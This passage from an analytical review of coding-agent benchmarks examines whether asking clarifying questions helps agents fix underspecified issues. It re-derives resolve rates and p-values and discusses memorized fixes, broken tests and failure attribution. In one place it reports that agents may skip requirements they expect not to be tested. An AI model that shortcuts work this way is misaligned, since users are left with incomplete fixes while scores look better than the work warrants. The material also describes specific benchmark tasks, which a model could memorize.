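The labels are less consistent than they appear from these totals. All three models asked for an example that reproduces the problem, but the judge called one request redundant, one unanswerable and one answerable. GPT-5 also asked for the LaTeX file, an intermediate text file that Sphinx writes before it makes the PDF, which may have affected its label. Differences in the full wording of the questions may explain some of the remaining inconsistency. The question counts are just as rough, since GPT-5 nano's request for the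 versions of four tools, along with settings, counts as one question.

CLARITI's screenshots may not help the agent much. The simulated user replies in text, so it can only describe them, and the shortened issue already mentions the unwanted spaces in the PDF. The LaTeX file would probably help more, because it would show whether Sphinx itself writes the spaces. GPT-5 got no credit for asking about this file, but it didn't need to ask the user. A coding agent with access to the project could run Sphinx on a small test document and read the LaTeX file it produces.

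## Measuring whether the final patch works

After asking its questions, the agent writes its patch. Vijayvargiya and colleagues run the same tests on patches from the full, hidden and interaction conditions, so each model's success rate with the complete issue is the baseline for its performance without the details.

### Resolve rates in the three conditions

In the interaction condition, the researchers required the agent to ask questions. They told it in the prompt that the user had held back helpful details, that its first step was to ask for them, and that it had at most three exchanges. Qwen 3 Coder often skipped the questions anyway, so the researchers added a phase in which it could only write questions and had to wait for the answers. Because these models rarely ask unprompted, their results without such instructions would be closer to those in the hidden condition.

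In the interaction condition, the agent is told that information is missing and can ask a user about it, while the hidden prompt doesn't mention that anything is missing. The warning alone might make the agent explore the code more carefully. Testing an agent with the warning but no user to ask would show how much of the gain comes from the user's answers.

The paper shows its resolve rates in a bar chart and states only some of them in the text, but readers can calculate the rest for the four older models from the percentages and p-values it reports. For example, Claude Haiku 3.5 resolved 26.8% of the issues after asking, which was 74% higher than its rate in the hidden condition, so its hidden rate was 26.8 / 1.74 = 15.4%.

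| Model | Hidden | Interaction | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 24.2% | 39.6% | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 15.4% | 26.8% | 33.8% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 5.6% | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.2% | 4.8% | 8.8% |

The interaction rates of the two Claude models come directly from the text, and the other ten figures are calculations. The hidden rates of Deepseek's model and Llama are the least certain because they depend on a p-value printed to only two digits.

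All four models solved more issues after asking questions, but none matched the rate it reached with the complete text. The Claude models gained 11 to 15 percentage points, while Deepseek's model and Llama gained less than two. Removing details also could not have lowered those two models' rates by much, since they solved only about one issue in ten even with the complete text.

The paper reports inconsistent interaction rates for the two newer models. Its text gives 46% for Qwen 3 Coder and 41.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. But it also splits each model's results by whether the agent learned which file to change, and combining the two groups gives about 55% for Qwen and 62% for Sonnet 4. Rounding can't explain gaps of 9 and 20 points, since the same calculation for the older Claude models comes within about a point of the stated rates. Which of the two newer models did better also depends on which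 figures are used. The higher figures seem more plausible, because 41.8% would put Sonnet 4 barely two points above Sonnet 3.5 despite a limit of 100 steps instead of 30, but that is only an inference.

The researchers also tested Sonnet 4 in the hidden condition on only 100 of the 500 issues, so a resolve rate near 40% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

### Whether the differences could be chance

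Vijayvargiya and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two results for the same issue. The p-value is the probability of seeing an improvement at least as large as the one observed if the conditions made no difference. They counted p-values below 0.05 as significant.

| Model | Hidden against interaction | Interaction against full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.34 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 9.12 × 10⁻⁶ |
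| Qwen 3 Coder | 3.54 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.91 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 8.55 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1.28 × 10⁻¹² |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2.18 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.65 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Deepseek-v2 | 0.0023 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0023 | 3.87 × 10⁻⁶ |

Every difference passes easily, but the p-values for the older models look too small. An agent either resolves an issue or doesn't, so the test comes down to counting the issues whose outcome changed. If asking turns w failures into successes and l successes into failures, the test statistic is:

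z = (w − l) / √(w + l)

Haiku resolved 57 more issues with interaction than without. If it gained 57 issues and lost none, z is 57/√57 = 7.55 and the p-value is 2.18 × 10⁻¹⁴, exactly the published figure. If it had gained 77 and lost 20, the p-value would be more than 100,000 times larger. The older models' other p-values are also consistent with gains and no losses wherever the published percentages allow a check.

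These models probably lost at least one issue, because an agent run twice on the same text rarely solves exactly the same set of issues. The researchers may have compared totals without matching outcomes issue by issue.

This hardly matters for the Claude models. Even if Haiku had lost 40 of the 77 issues it solved without asking, the p-value for its gain would still be below one in a million. It matters more for Deepseek's model and Llama, because each gained only about eight issues. If either had also lost eight issues it solved without asking, its p-value would rise to 0.051 and the gain would no longer be significant.

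Sonnet 4's first p-value is puzzling for a different reason. To reach it on 100 matched issues, the model would have to resolve at least 74 more of them after asking, but both of its reported interaction rates are below 74%.

### Three summaries of the same gain

Three common ways to express how much an agent gains by asking give very different percentages. The table shows all three for one set of resolve rates from the experiments with CLARITI: 22.4% hidden, 36.8% with interaction and 41.6% full.

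| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative improvement over hidden | (36.8 − 22.4) / 22.4 | 64% |
| Interaction as a share of full | 36.8 / 41.6 | 88% |
| Share of the loss recovered | (36.8 − 22.4) / (41.6 − 22.4) | 75% |

Relative improvement depends heavily on how low the hidden rate is. A model that goes from solving 1% of issues to solving 2% has improved by 100%. The "up to 74%" that *Ambig-SWE* highlights is also a relative improvement. It belongs to Haiku, whose gain in percentage points was smaller than Sonnet 3.5's.

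The share of full is misleadingly high for an agent whose questions achieve nothing. In the worked example, such an agent would stay at 22.4%, its result without the missing details, and its share of full would still be 54%.

The share of the loss recovered is 0% when the agent gains nothing from asking and 100% when asking makes up for all the missing details, so it comes closest to what most readers want to know. But it divides one difference by another, so errors in the hidden rate have a large effect. If the hidden rate of 22.4% came from only 100 issues, as Sonnet 4's did, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 14% to 31%, and the share recovered anywhere from 56% to 82%.

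For the four older models, the summaries come out as follows.

| Model | Relative improvement | Share of full | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64% | 80% | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 74% | 79% | 62% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 29% | 59% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50% | 55% | 29% |

Vijayvargiya and colleagues correctly describe the Claude models' 80% in one place as a share of their performance with the complete issue, but elsewhere they mistakenly call it the share of lost performance that the models recovered. By asking questions, the two models recovered a little over 60% of what they had lost. Llama's 50% improvement amounts to about eight more issues resolved out of 500.

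### The effect of learning a file path

The simulated user had access to the names of the files the developers had changed. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared the issues where it gave the agent a file path with those where it didn't. The counts in brackets are whole numbers that fit the published percentages.

| Model | Resolved with a path | Resolved without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 59.5% (25 of 42) | 37.9% (162 of 427) |
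| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 36.9% (41 of 111) | 24.8% (84 of 339) |
| Deepseek-v2 | 13.2% (19 of 144) | 4.6% (15 of 325) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3% (9 of 142) | 4.3% (14 of 327) |

An agent that is given a path doesn't have to search for it, which should help most when the agent has only 30 steps. The differences for Haiku and Deepseek's model are too large to be chance. Sonnet 3.5 has the widest gap, nearly 22 points, but it learned a path on only 42 issues, so a gap of 6 points would also fit the data. Llama's two-point difference could easily be chance.

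Deepseek's model did worse without a path than in the hidden condition, and the researchers conclude that it relies on paths. But the result without a path covers only 325 issues, while the hidden result covers all 500. At its hidden rate of about 5.6%, the model would have solved 18 of those 325, compared with the 15 it did solve. A fair comparison would use its hidden results on the same 325 issues.

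Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse on the issues where it obtained a file path. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this to the model following a fixed routine instead of adapting to the information it receives. It also had up to 100 steps, enough to find the file itself, so a path would have saved it little work. The issues where it received paths may also have been harder. A slight drop over roughly 90 issues isn't strong evidence for any of these explanations.

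### Fixes that the model remembers or guesses

An agent in the hidden condition can fill a gap from memory or with a good guess, and we often can't tell which it did. Qwen 3 Coder's fix for the issue about two-digit years, for example, could have come from knowing the date standards or from having seen the developers' fix in training. Vijayvargiya and colleagues note that models rarely fixed an issue by confident assertion in the hidden condition, where most had to work from the code.

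*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports clearer evidence of memorization in newer models. OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns on each Verified task trying to get other models to reveal what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix for a Django issue from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5, given only the task's identifier and a one-line paraphrase, recalled the fix for the astropy issue about `NdarrayMixin`, including the file, the method and the exact wording of a code comment. A model that remembers that fix can use it without the class names that the shortened version of the issue hides.

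These probes show that the memory exists, but they don't measure how often an agent uses it in ordinary work. The models probed are also newer than the six in *Ambig-SWE*.

The effect of memory on the results depends on which conditions it helps in. Suppose that in the worked example, the model can solve ten of every hundred issues from memory in any condition. Not counting those solutions lowers each rate by ten points, to 12.4, 26.8 and 31.6. The relative improvement rises from 64% to 116% and the share of full falls from 88% to 85%, but the share of the loss recovered stays at 75% because it uses only differences between conditions.

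If an agent has memorized just the detail that the experimenter removed, that mainly raises the hidden rate and makes asking look less useful than it would be on an unfamiliar project. The complete issue may also help the agent recall the fix better than a vague summary does. Shortening the issue then removes a cue as well as information, so the loss looks larger than it should.

### Tests that demand more than the issue

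Even the full issue text is sometimes not enough to pass the tests, because they require something it never mentions. OpenAI looked for such cases among 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had faults in the tests or description serious enough to make the task extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable programmer.

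In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests pass only if the fix is written in a particular way. For example, one issue is a request for Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, to take account of type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct patch fails if its function has a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. One sympy issue describes a single missing root in a calculation, but the developers fixed three issues in the same pull request and the tests cover all three. Another 5.1% of tasks have other faults.

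The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a model kept failing them. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the remaining 362 tasks.

Asking the user is unlikely to help with these tasks. The simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* doesn't have the tests, so it can supply a required name only if the developers mentioned it. A model that has memorized details of the project has a better chance. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a new Django setting called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a setting was added around version 4.1.

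Impossible tasks lower all three resolve rates in the same proportion if an agent fails them in every condition. This shrinks the gains in percentage points but doesn't change the three summaries. With 82 impossible tasks among the 500, the worked example's gain of 14.4 points would be 17.2 points on the 418 solvable tasks.

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 because it believed that gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points to a possible strategic motive, since leaked tasks can make a company's rivals look better. But anyone can check the examples of faulty tests, which are public.

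OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. The faults include tests that are too strict, tests that check too little, missing requirements and misleading descriptions. Yet the best models had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, through weak tests, memory or lucky guesses.

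### Gaps in tasks written from scratch

Writing new tasks avoids remembered fixes, but it doesn't guarantee that the task descriptions are complete. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 original tasks, and found underspecified prompts in 29 of them.

Yao and colleagues have a language model write extra tests based on the task's description and keep only those that the benchmark's own solution passes. They then run these tests on patches that already passed the official ones. When a patch fails an extra test, either the agent overlooked a requirement or the description never made it clear. Yao and colleagues blame the description if it doesn't state the requirement and more than half of the models usually miss it.

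One task, for the text-interface library Textual, is to add a flag called `is_following_end` to a scrolling log. Based on the task description, the flag could mean either that the view is at the end of the log, or that the view is at the end and automatic scrolling is on. The benchmark's solution uses the second meaning, while all 30 audited patches use the first.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that agents may also recognise a requirement but skip it because they don't expect it to be tested. Some of the 29 descriptions may therefore be clear enough.

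These gaps don't lower the agents' official scores, because the official tests don't check the disputed behaviour. Yao and colleagues excluded the opposite case, in which a test demands something unstated, so their count doesn't measure how common unfair tests like the one for `get_annotation` are. It does show that even a description written to be complete can have two possible meanings.

Weak tests cause a different error by accepting bad patches. Yao and colleagues audited 805 passing patches by GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Verified and rejected 61, which lowered the model's resolve rate from 80.5% to 74.4%. Language models wrote and reviewed the extra tests, so some of the rejections may be wrong. In a three-condition experiment, weak tests could inflate the hidden rate most, because an agent that doesn't know about a special case will probably leave it out, and the tests may not check for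 it. Nobody has audited the *Ambig-SWE* patches this way.

### Help that gives away the solution

Benchmark designers can make unfair tests fairer by telling the agent what the tests expect, but this may give away part of the fix. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) tests how much to reveal. The hint it recommends, a declaration, covers only the names that connect the patch with the tests. For each one, it gives the name, its kind (such as function or class), where it goes and how to call it. Fuller hints also describe how the code should behave, and a language model with access to the developers' fix writes those descriptions.

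For a task that adds language detection to Ansible, a tool for managing servers, the declaration gives the function's name, its file and its two inputs. The full hint also gives the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise. It is 13 times as long and includes several decisions that the agent was supposed to make.

On 68 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 10.3% without hints, 29.4% with declarations and 72.1% with both declarations and descriptions. The last figure may not be reliable, because the same model solved only 27.9% in another experiment in the same paper, which gave it the same kinds of information for the same tasks in a different layout. There was also only one run per task. The improvement from declarations alone is better supported, since two other models also improved with them, by 12 and 18 points.

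As *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* argues, a higher solve rate can't show whether a hint replaced guesswork or supplied part of the answer. The gain from asking in *Ambig-SWE* has the same problem, because the user may pass on either a requirement or a developer's remark about the fix. But declarations could improve the experiment if agents received them in all three conditions. They would supply the names that the tests require, so fewer correct patches would fail, and the comparison would still measure the effect of the missing details.

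### Comparisons that survive these faults

The safest comparison is between a single model's results in the hidden and interaction conditions. Unfair tests count against the agent in both conditions, and a fix the model remembers in both does not affect the difference. The older Claude models' gains of 11 and 15 points are too large to be due to chance, even if the published p-values are wrong. The share of each gain that comes from learning the missing requirements is less certain, because the user's answers can also contain file paths or parts of the fix.

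The comparison between the interaction and full conditions is less exact, because the agent sees the developers' whole discussion only in the full condition and can learn file paths from the user only in the interaction condition. The Claude models still scored 7 to 10 points lower with interaction than in the full condition, so asking didn't fully restore their performance. The gap might have been wider if the user hadn't known the file paths.

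Comparisons between models are even weaker, because models differ in what they have memorized, and Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder were allowed more steps and used a later version of the scaffold. Among the four older models, which ran under the same limits, the Claude models clearly recovered more of their loss than Llama and Deepseek's model. Ranking those last two would be a mistake, because one or two issues could reverse their order.

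Resolve rates are the least reliable measure, because every fault in the tests and every fix an agent remembers affects them directly. An experimenter could remove many of the impossible tasks by first running each agent several times on the complete issues and keeping only the issues it usually solves. Repeated runs are essential, because an agent that solves an issue once by luck will probably fail it the next time, and the experimenter would then wrongly blame the missing details.

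## How far success at one stage carries over to the next

A high score at one stage doesn't guarantee a high score at the next. An agent can ask good questions and still write a bad patch, or write a good patch without asking any. In *Ambig-SWE*, scores at different stages often don't match.

### Where the scores separate

The table compares five models' scores. The first column of figures shows the share of shortened issues on which each model asked a question under the neutral prompt, when asking was optional. The other two columns come from the interaction condition, where asking was required. The paper's text doesn't give an information gain figure for Deepseek-v2.

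| Model | Asked when optional | Information gain | Resolved after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0.179 | 46% or 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 0.171 | 41.8% or 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0.136 | 39.6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0.135 | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 0.101 | 4.8% |

The paper's figures for the two newer models conflict, so the table gives both. Another reason to prefer Sonnet 4's higher rate is that the lower one, 41.8%, would make the model worse than the older Sonnet 3.5 when given the complete issue. The paper reports that Sonnet 4 performs 89% as well after asking as it does with the complete issue, so 41.8% after asking would imply only 47% with the complete issue.

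How readily a model asks questions predicts very little about its other results. Qwen never asked when it had the choice, but got the most information when forced to. Llama asked about more than twice as many shortened issues as Sonnet 3.5, but learned the least and solved the fewest.

The models rank in nearly the same order on information gain and resolve rate, so these two measures seem to agree better, but that is also roughly the models' order of programming ability. Sonnet 3.5 resolved more issues than Haiku after gaining the same amount of information, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues take as a sign that using information matters as much as getting it. But Sonnet's lead was about the same in the hidden condition, when there were no answers to use. It resolved 1.57 times as many issues as Haiku in that condition and 1.48 times as many after asking, which again suggests that Sonnet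 is better at programming.

Qwen is a better example of a model that makes poor use of answers. The researchers read through its runs and found that it would get information from the user, then explore the code until it found the same information again. It averaged about 65 steps per issue with or without a user. Sonnet 4 went from 65 steps to 75 when it could ask questions. Asking helped both models solve more issues but didn't reduce the number of steps they took.

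Skill at fully specified tasks doesn't carry over reliably to conversations either. Scale Labs gave models the same software tasks in two forms, one with all the requirements stated at the start and one in which a simulated user revealed and revised them along the way. The best models solved roughly 50% of the tasks when they had all the requirements at the start and 25% when they didn't. In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues tested ten models on three sets of programming problems and found that the ranking often changed greatly once the models had to get details from a simulated user. The four older models in *Ambig-SWE* ranked in the same order in all three conditions, but their abilities were so far apart that a change would have been surprising.

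### Why the scores can't be multiplied

Multiplying the share of gaps an agent notices by the share of issues it resolves after asking underestimates its overall success. The product counts every issue on which the agent does not ask as a failure, but the agent can often find the missing detail in the code or guess it. For Claude Sonnet 3.5 under the neutral prompt, the product is 0.19 × 39.6% = 7.5%, yet the model resolved 24.2% of the issues in the hidden condition, where it could not ask.

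Information gain can't be a factor in such a product because it is a distance between two texts. A gain of 0.136, for example, doesn't mean that the agent learned 13.6% of the missing information.

The agents also worked under different instructions at each stage. In the test of noticing, the prompt lets the agent decide whether anything is missing, but in the interaction condition, the prompt tells the agent that something is missing. Sonnet's 39.6% is therefore the rate for an agent that already knows it should ask, and it may not apply to one that has to work this out itself.

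### An agent left to decide for itself

A better estimate combines the two resolve rates according to how often the agent asks. If M is the miss rate, then on shortened issues:

resolve rate when asking is optional = (1 − M) × interaction rate + M × hidden rate

Sonnet 3.5 had a miss rate of 0.81 under the neutral prompt, so its estimate is:

0.19 × 39.6% + 0.81 × 24.2% = 7.5% + 19.6% = 27.1%

That is only about three points better than never asking, and would recover about 12% of the performance the model lost because of the missing details. Requiring the model to ask questions gained 15 points and recovered 61% of the loss.

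The same calculation for the other older models gives the estimates below, between the measured extremes of never asking and always asking.

| Model | Hidden | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 24.2% | 27.1% | 38.2% | 38.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 15.4% | 15.7% | 16.5% | 19.3% | 26.8% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 5.6% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
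| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.2% | 3.9% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.8% |

Haiku would benefit little from its questions under any of the prompts, because it rarely asks any. Llama would get nearly all of its small benefit under the moderate prompt, but only because it asks about almost everything. The estimate covers only shortened issues, so it isn't lowered by Llama's questions on 95% of the complete ones. Qwen 3 Coder has a miss rate of 1, so its estimate equals its hidden rate, however much it learns when forced to ask.

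These estimates depend on the assumption that agents ask about typical issues. At a miss rate of 0.81, Sonnet 3.5 would ask about 95 of the 500 shortened issues. It solved 77 more issues when it was required to ask questions. It would still reach the full 39.6% if all 77 were among those 95, but would stay at 24.2% if none were. An agent that is better at noticing serious gaps than trivial ones should do better than the estimate.

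Voluntary questions would also have to be as useful as compulsory ones, and they probably are not. An agent told that details are hidden has reason to keep asking until it has them all, while one that chooses to ask may stop after clearing up a single doubt. However, some agents counted as silent may have asked after the third turn and got useful answers. An agent that asks nothing may also perform differently from agents in the hidden condition, because the neutral prompt tells it to make sure it has all the information it needs.

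The hidden rate of 24.2% is itself calculated from a published p-value, and each percentage point of error in it shifts Sonnet's neutral estimate by 0.8 points. *Ambig-SWE* reports only whether the agents in the optional experiment asked questions. Running the tests on their patches would give a measured rate in place of the estimate.

### Assigning each failure to a stage

Zhou and colleagues connect the stages within a single run by looking for where each failed attempt first went wrong. Each of the 163 issues in *SWE-RPG* has a reconstructed list of unstated requirements and a reference plan, both based on the change the developers accepted. The researchers ran six recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, in three scaffolds (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode). Each combination attempted every issue twice, for a total of nearly 5,900 runs.

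On average they resolved 31.5% of the issues. The best combination, Kimi K3 in OpenCode, resolved 49.7%.

For each unresolved run, GPT-5.6 Sol reads the issue, the references and a log of the agent's work without the bulky, irrelevant tool output. It then names the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong: understanding the requirements, planning, writing the code, or something else, such as running out of time. By this method, 46.7% of all runs, or 68% of the unresolved ones, failed mainly at requirements or planning.

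| Stage blamed | Share of all runs, lowest to highest combination |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 24.5% to 46.0% |
| Planning | 5.5% to 17.8% |
| Writing the code | 7.4% to 37.4% |

The label "requirements" here covers both stages that come before the patch in *Ambig-SWE*. The agents have nobody to ask, so one that noticed the open question and guessed wrong gets the same label as one that never noticed it.

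The judge matched the consensus of human reviewers on 46 of the 50 unresolved runs that Zhou and colleagues checked. That is good agreement, but with such a small sample the true rate could be from about 81% to 97%. The sample is also too small to show whether the judge is equally accurate for all 18 combinations of model and scaffold.

Even a perfectly accurate judge would tend to blame the early stages, because the rule is to pick the first mistake rather than the decisive one. In the OpenRefine issue, for example, an agent might never consider whether the fix should leave comma-separated files alone, but still change only the code for tab-separated files and then make a programming error. The judge could blame the requirements, although that oversight did no harm. So some of the runs in the 46.7% might have failed even if someone had supplied the missing requirements or a better plan.

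Comparing successful and failed runs would help here. If agents overlook nearly as many requirements when they succeed as when they fail, the oversights can't explain much of the failure. Zhou and colleagues measured how many points from the references each agent covered, but report only averages for each scaffold.

Those averages should be read with caution because the judge can credit only what appears in the log. An agent that edits the right file without explaining why may look as if it had no plan. OpenCode's agents covered 43.8% of the reference points about where to make the change, compared with 79.7% for Claude Code's, and 31.1% of the points about how to make it, compared with 64.5%. Yet the two resolved nearly the same share of issues, 33.0% for OpenCode and 32.8% for Claude Code.

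The scaffold can also change which stage the judge blames for failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved about 40% of the issues in both Codex and Claude Code. In Codex, the judge attributed failure to requirements in 26.4% of runs and to coding in 23.9%. In Claude Code, the figures were 40.5% and 7.4%. The scaffold may have changed how the model worked, or the different log formats may have led the judge to distinguish requirements failures from coding failures differently. Either way, anyone using these results to improve the two combinations would start with a different stage for each.

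### Testing understanding apart from the software

Li and colleagues ask the agent directly what it understood, whereas a judge that reads logs has to infer it. The tasks in *SWE-Clar* come from Upwork jobs for new software that paid at least $4,000 each, so they differ from shortened issues in more than their missing details. The agent starts with an incomplete request and some project files and is told to question the client, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent would ask unprompted.

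When the agent decides it knows enough, the researchers freeze everything it has learned from the client and the files, and start two separate runs from that record. In one, the agent builds the software without further help, and the researchers run acceptance tests on the finished software. In the other, the agent answers questions about how the software should behave, and may read files but not run anything.

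The runs have to be separate because a question can reveal a requirement. An agent asked "Which cancellations qualify for a refund?" learns that some don't, and could change its program to match.

Each of the 512 questions, about five per task, has acceptance tests that check the same requirement as the question. GPT-5.6 Luna compares each answer with a reference answer and gives it 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it is correct but omits something important, and 0 if it contradicts the requirement or contains nothing useful. The clarification score is the average of these marks, and the implementation score is the share of tasks in which the software passes every test.

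| Model | Clarification score | Single requirements passed | Implementation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5% | 88.5% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.0% | 87.2% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.3% | 86.7% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1% | 84.4% | 57% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 81.3% | 85.9% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 76.8% | 82.4% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.9% | 82.2% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.8% | 82.7% | 49% |
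| GLM-5.3 Flash | 73.2% | 77.8% | 39% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on clarification and 67% on building the software, but most of that gap comes from the scoring rather than from losses between understanding a task and building it. The clarification score gives credit for each requirement separately, while the build score counts a task as failed if even one requirement fails. Astra's software met 88.5% of the individual requirements. With five requirements per task and failures scattered at random, it would pass every test on only about 54% of tasks. It actually did so on 67%, so its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks.

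The experiment uses Luna as the judge, client and supervisor, and also tests it as one of the agents. Li and colleagues say that people who checked samples of Luna's marking agreed with it, but they don't say how often.

### Changing only what the agent knows

The researchers repeated all 100 tasks twice with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, once with no client to ask and once with the complete requirements supplied at the start. These runs correspond to the hidden and full conditions in *Ambig-SWE*, and the original run, with a client, corresponds to its interaction condition.

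| Model | Information | Clarification score | Implementation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No client | 41.4% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Client to ask | 71.8% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Complete requirements | 93.1% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | No client | 35.1% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Client to ask | 73.2% | 39% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Complete requirements | 96.2% | 71% |

By asking questions, Luna recovered 62% of the implementation score it had lost, and Flash recovered 52%. All four increases in implementation score are unlikely to be due to chance. The smallest is Luna's gain of 26 points from complete requirements, with a 95% confidence interval of 14 to 37 points.

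The very low scores without a client probably overstate how badly the agents misunderstood the job. The tests call the software using specific names and formats, which an agent may be able to learn only by asking, so software that behaves correctly could fail because the tests can't call it. Even with complete requirements, Luna failed 25 of the 100 tasks and Flash failed 29, although both could explain nearly all of the requirements.

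Li and colleagues also let the same two models keep questioning the client while they wrote the software. Luna's implementation score fell from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%, and both models' clarification scores fell too. The researchers suggest that the agents confused their old assumptions with the newer answers. The main results describe agents that finish asking questions before they start to build, and agents that ask while building may do much worse.

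### One requirement at a time

Each question has matching tests, so Li and colleagues can check whether an agent that explains a requirement correctly also implements it. The next table shows their results, averaged over the nine models.

| Answer | Share of all requirements | Passed the tests | Failed the tests | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.7% | 59.9% | 6.9% | 90% |
| Partial | 25.0% | 20.4% | 4.6% | 82% |
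| Incorrect | 8.3% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 46% |

An agent is much more likely to implement a requirement that it can explain. But agents explain requirements correctly so often that 43% of the failed requirements are ones they had explained correctly, more than either the partly or the wrongly explained ones. Many failures in these tasks therefore happen after the agent has understood what to do. *SWE-RPG* places most of its failures before the coding starts, but its agents had nobody to ask, and it attributes each failure to the earliest mistake.

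In one task, Luna correctly explained that the program should raise an error if the historical data is badly formed, and return empty results if the data is valid but empty. But its code first converts any input into a list, so an empty dictionary, which should cause an error, becomes a valid empty list and the program raises no error.

In another case, Luna described how a filter should work but didn't mention what should happen when nothing matches. Its answer earned half a mark. The software it built still returned a valid empty result, as the client wanted, and passed.

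Some of these mismatches may be due to chance. The answers and the software come from separate runs, so an agent that is unsure about a detail may decide it differently in each. Repeating both runs several times from the same frozen conversation would show how often this happens.

Li and colleagues also recorded which requirements the client had fully explained by the end of the conversation. Leaving out unusually short and long conversations, the models had on average obtained between 34% and 54% of the requirements missing from the original materials. When the client had fully explained a requirement, between 82% and 94% of the answers about it were correct, depending on the model. The models more often failed to get the information than misunderstood it, since only about 200 of the 1,532 partial or incorrect answers concerned a requirement that the client had fully explained.

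### What the correlation can show

Across the nine models, the clarification and implementation scores have a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean that they rise together in a straight line. With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.98. This interval is too narrow because its calculation treats the models as independent, and seven of them come from three developers.

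A more capable model probably explains requirements better and also programs better, so the correlation between the two scores would be just as high even if understanding had no effect on the software. The same is true of information gain and resolve rate in *Ambig-SWE*.

Comparing requirements within each model avoids this problem, because the model's general ability stays the same. All nine models passed the tests more often on requirements they had explained correctly than on those they had explained partly or wrongly. But complicated requirements are harder to explain and to program, so difficulty could also produce this pattern.

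The experiment with three levels of information is stronger evidence, since the model and the tasks stay the same and only the information changes. It also provides a rough check on the correlation. A straight line fitted to the nine models rises by about 1.4 points of implementation score for each point of clarification score. When Luna received the complete requirements instead of having to ask, its implementation score rose by 26 points and its clarification score by 21.3, a ratio of 1.2. Flash's scores rose by 32 and 23.0, a ratio of 1.4. If general ability explained the whole correlation, there would be no reason to expect these figures to be so close. But they come only from the two models with the lowest clarification scores, and complete requirements may help in ways that the questions don't measure, for example by giving the agent an exact text to consult while it programs.

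Swapping the two models' frozen conversations would separate the two explanations more clearly. For example, GLM-5.3 Flash could build the software from GPT-6 Astra's conversations with the client. If Flash's implementation score rose from 39% to near Astra's 67%, most of the difference between the models would come from what they had learned by asking. If the score hardly changed, the difference would come from programming. Li and colleagues don't report such a test, although their design makes it easy to run.

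## What happens to the patch when one stage is improved

If agents write bad patches because they do badly at an earlier stage, improving that stage alone should produce better patches. Researchers have tried improving how agents notice missing information, which questions they ask, and how they manage the whole conversation. Resolve rates rose in all three cases, but a rise is evidence about a particular stage only if the other stages didn't change.

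### A second agent that watches for gaps

In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Edwards and Schuster assign coding and the decision to ask the user to separate agents. A main agent explores the project and edits files, while an intent agent reads the record of that work and decides whether the task lacks something the user would have to supply. For comparison, they ran a single agent that does both jobs. All agents ran in OpenHands on a shortened version of SWE-bench Verified.

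The March 2026 abstract reports results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a June revision adds an open model, Kimi K2.6. The table gives the revised figures as reported in *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary for users of OpenAI's Codex. That summary does not include a hidden rate for Kimi.

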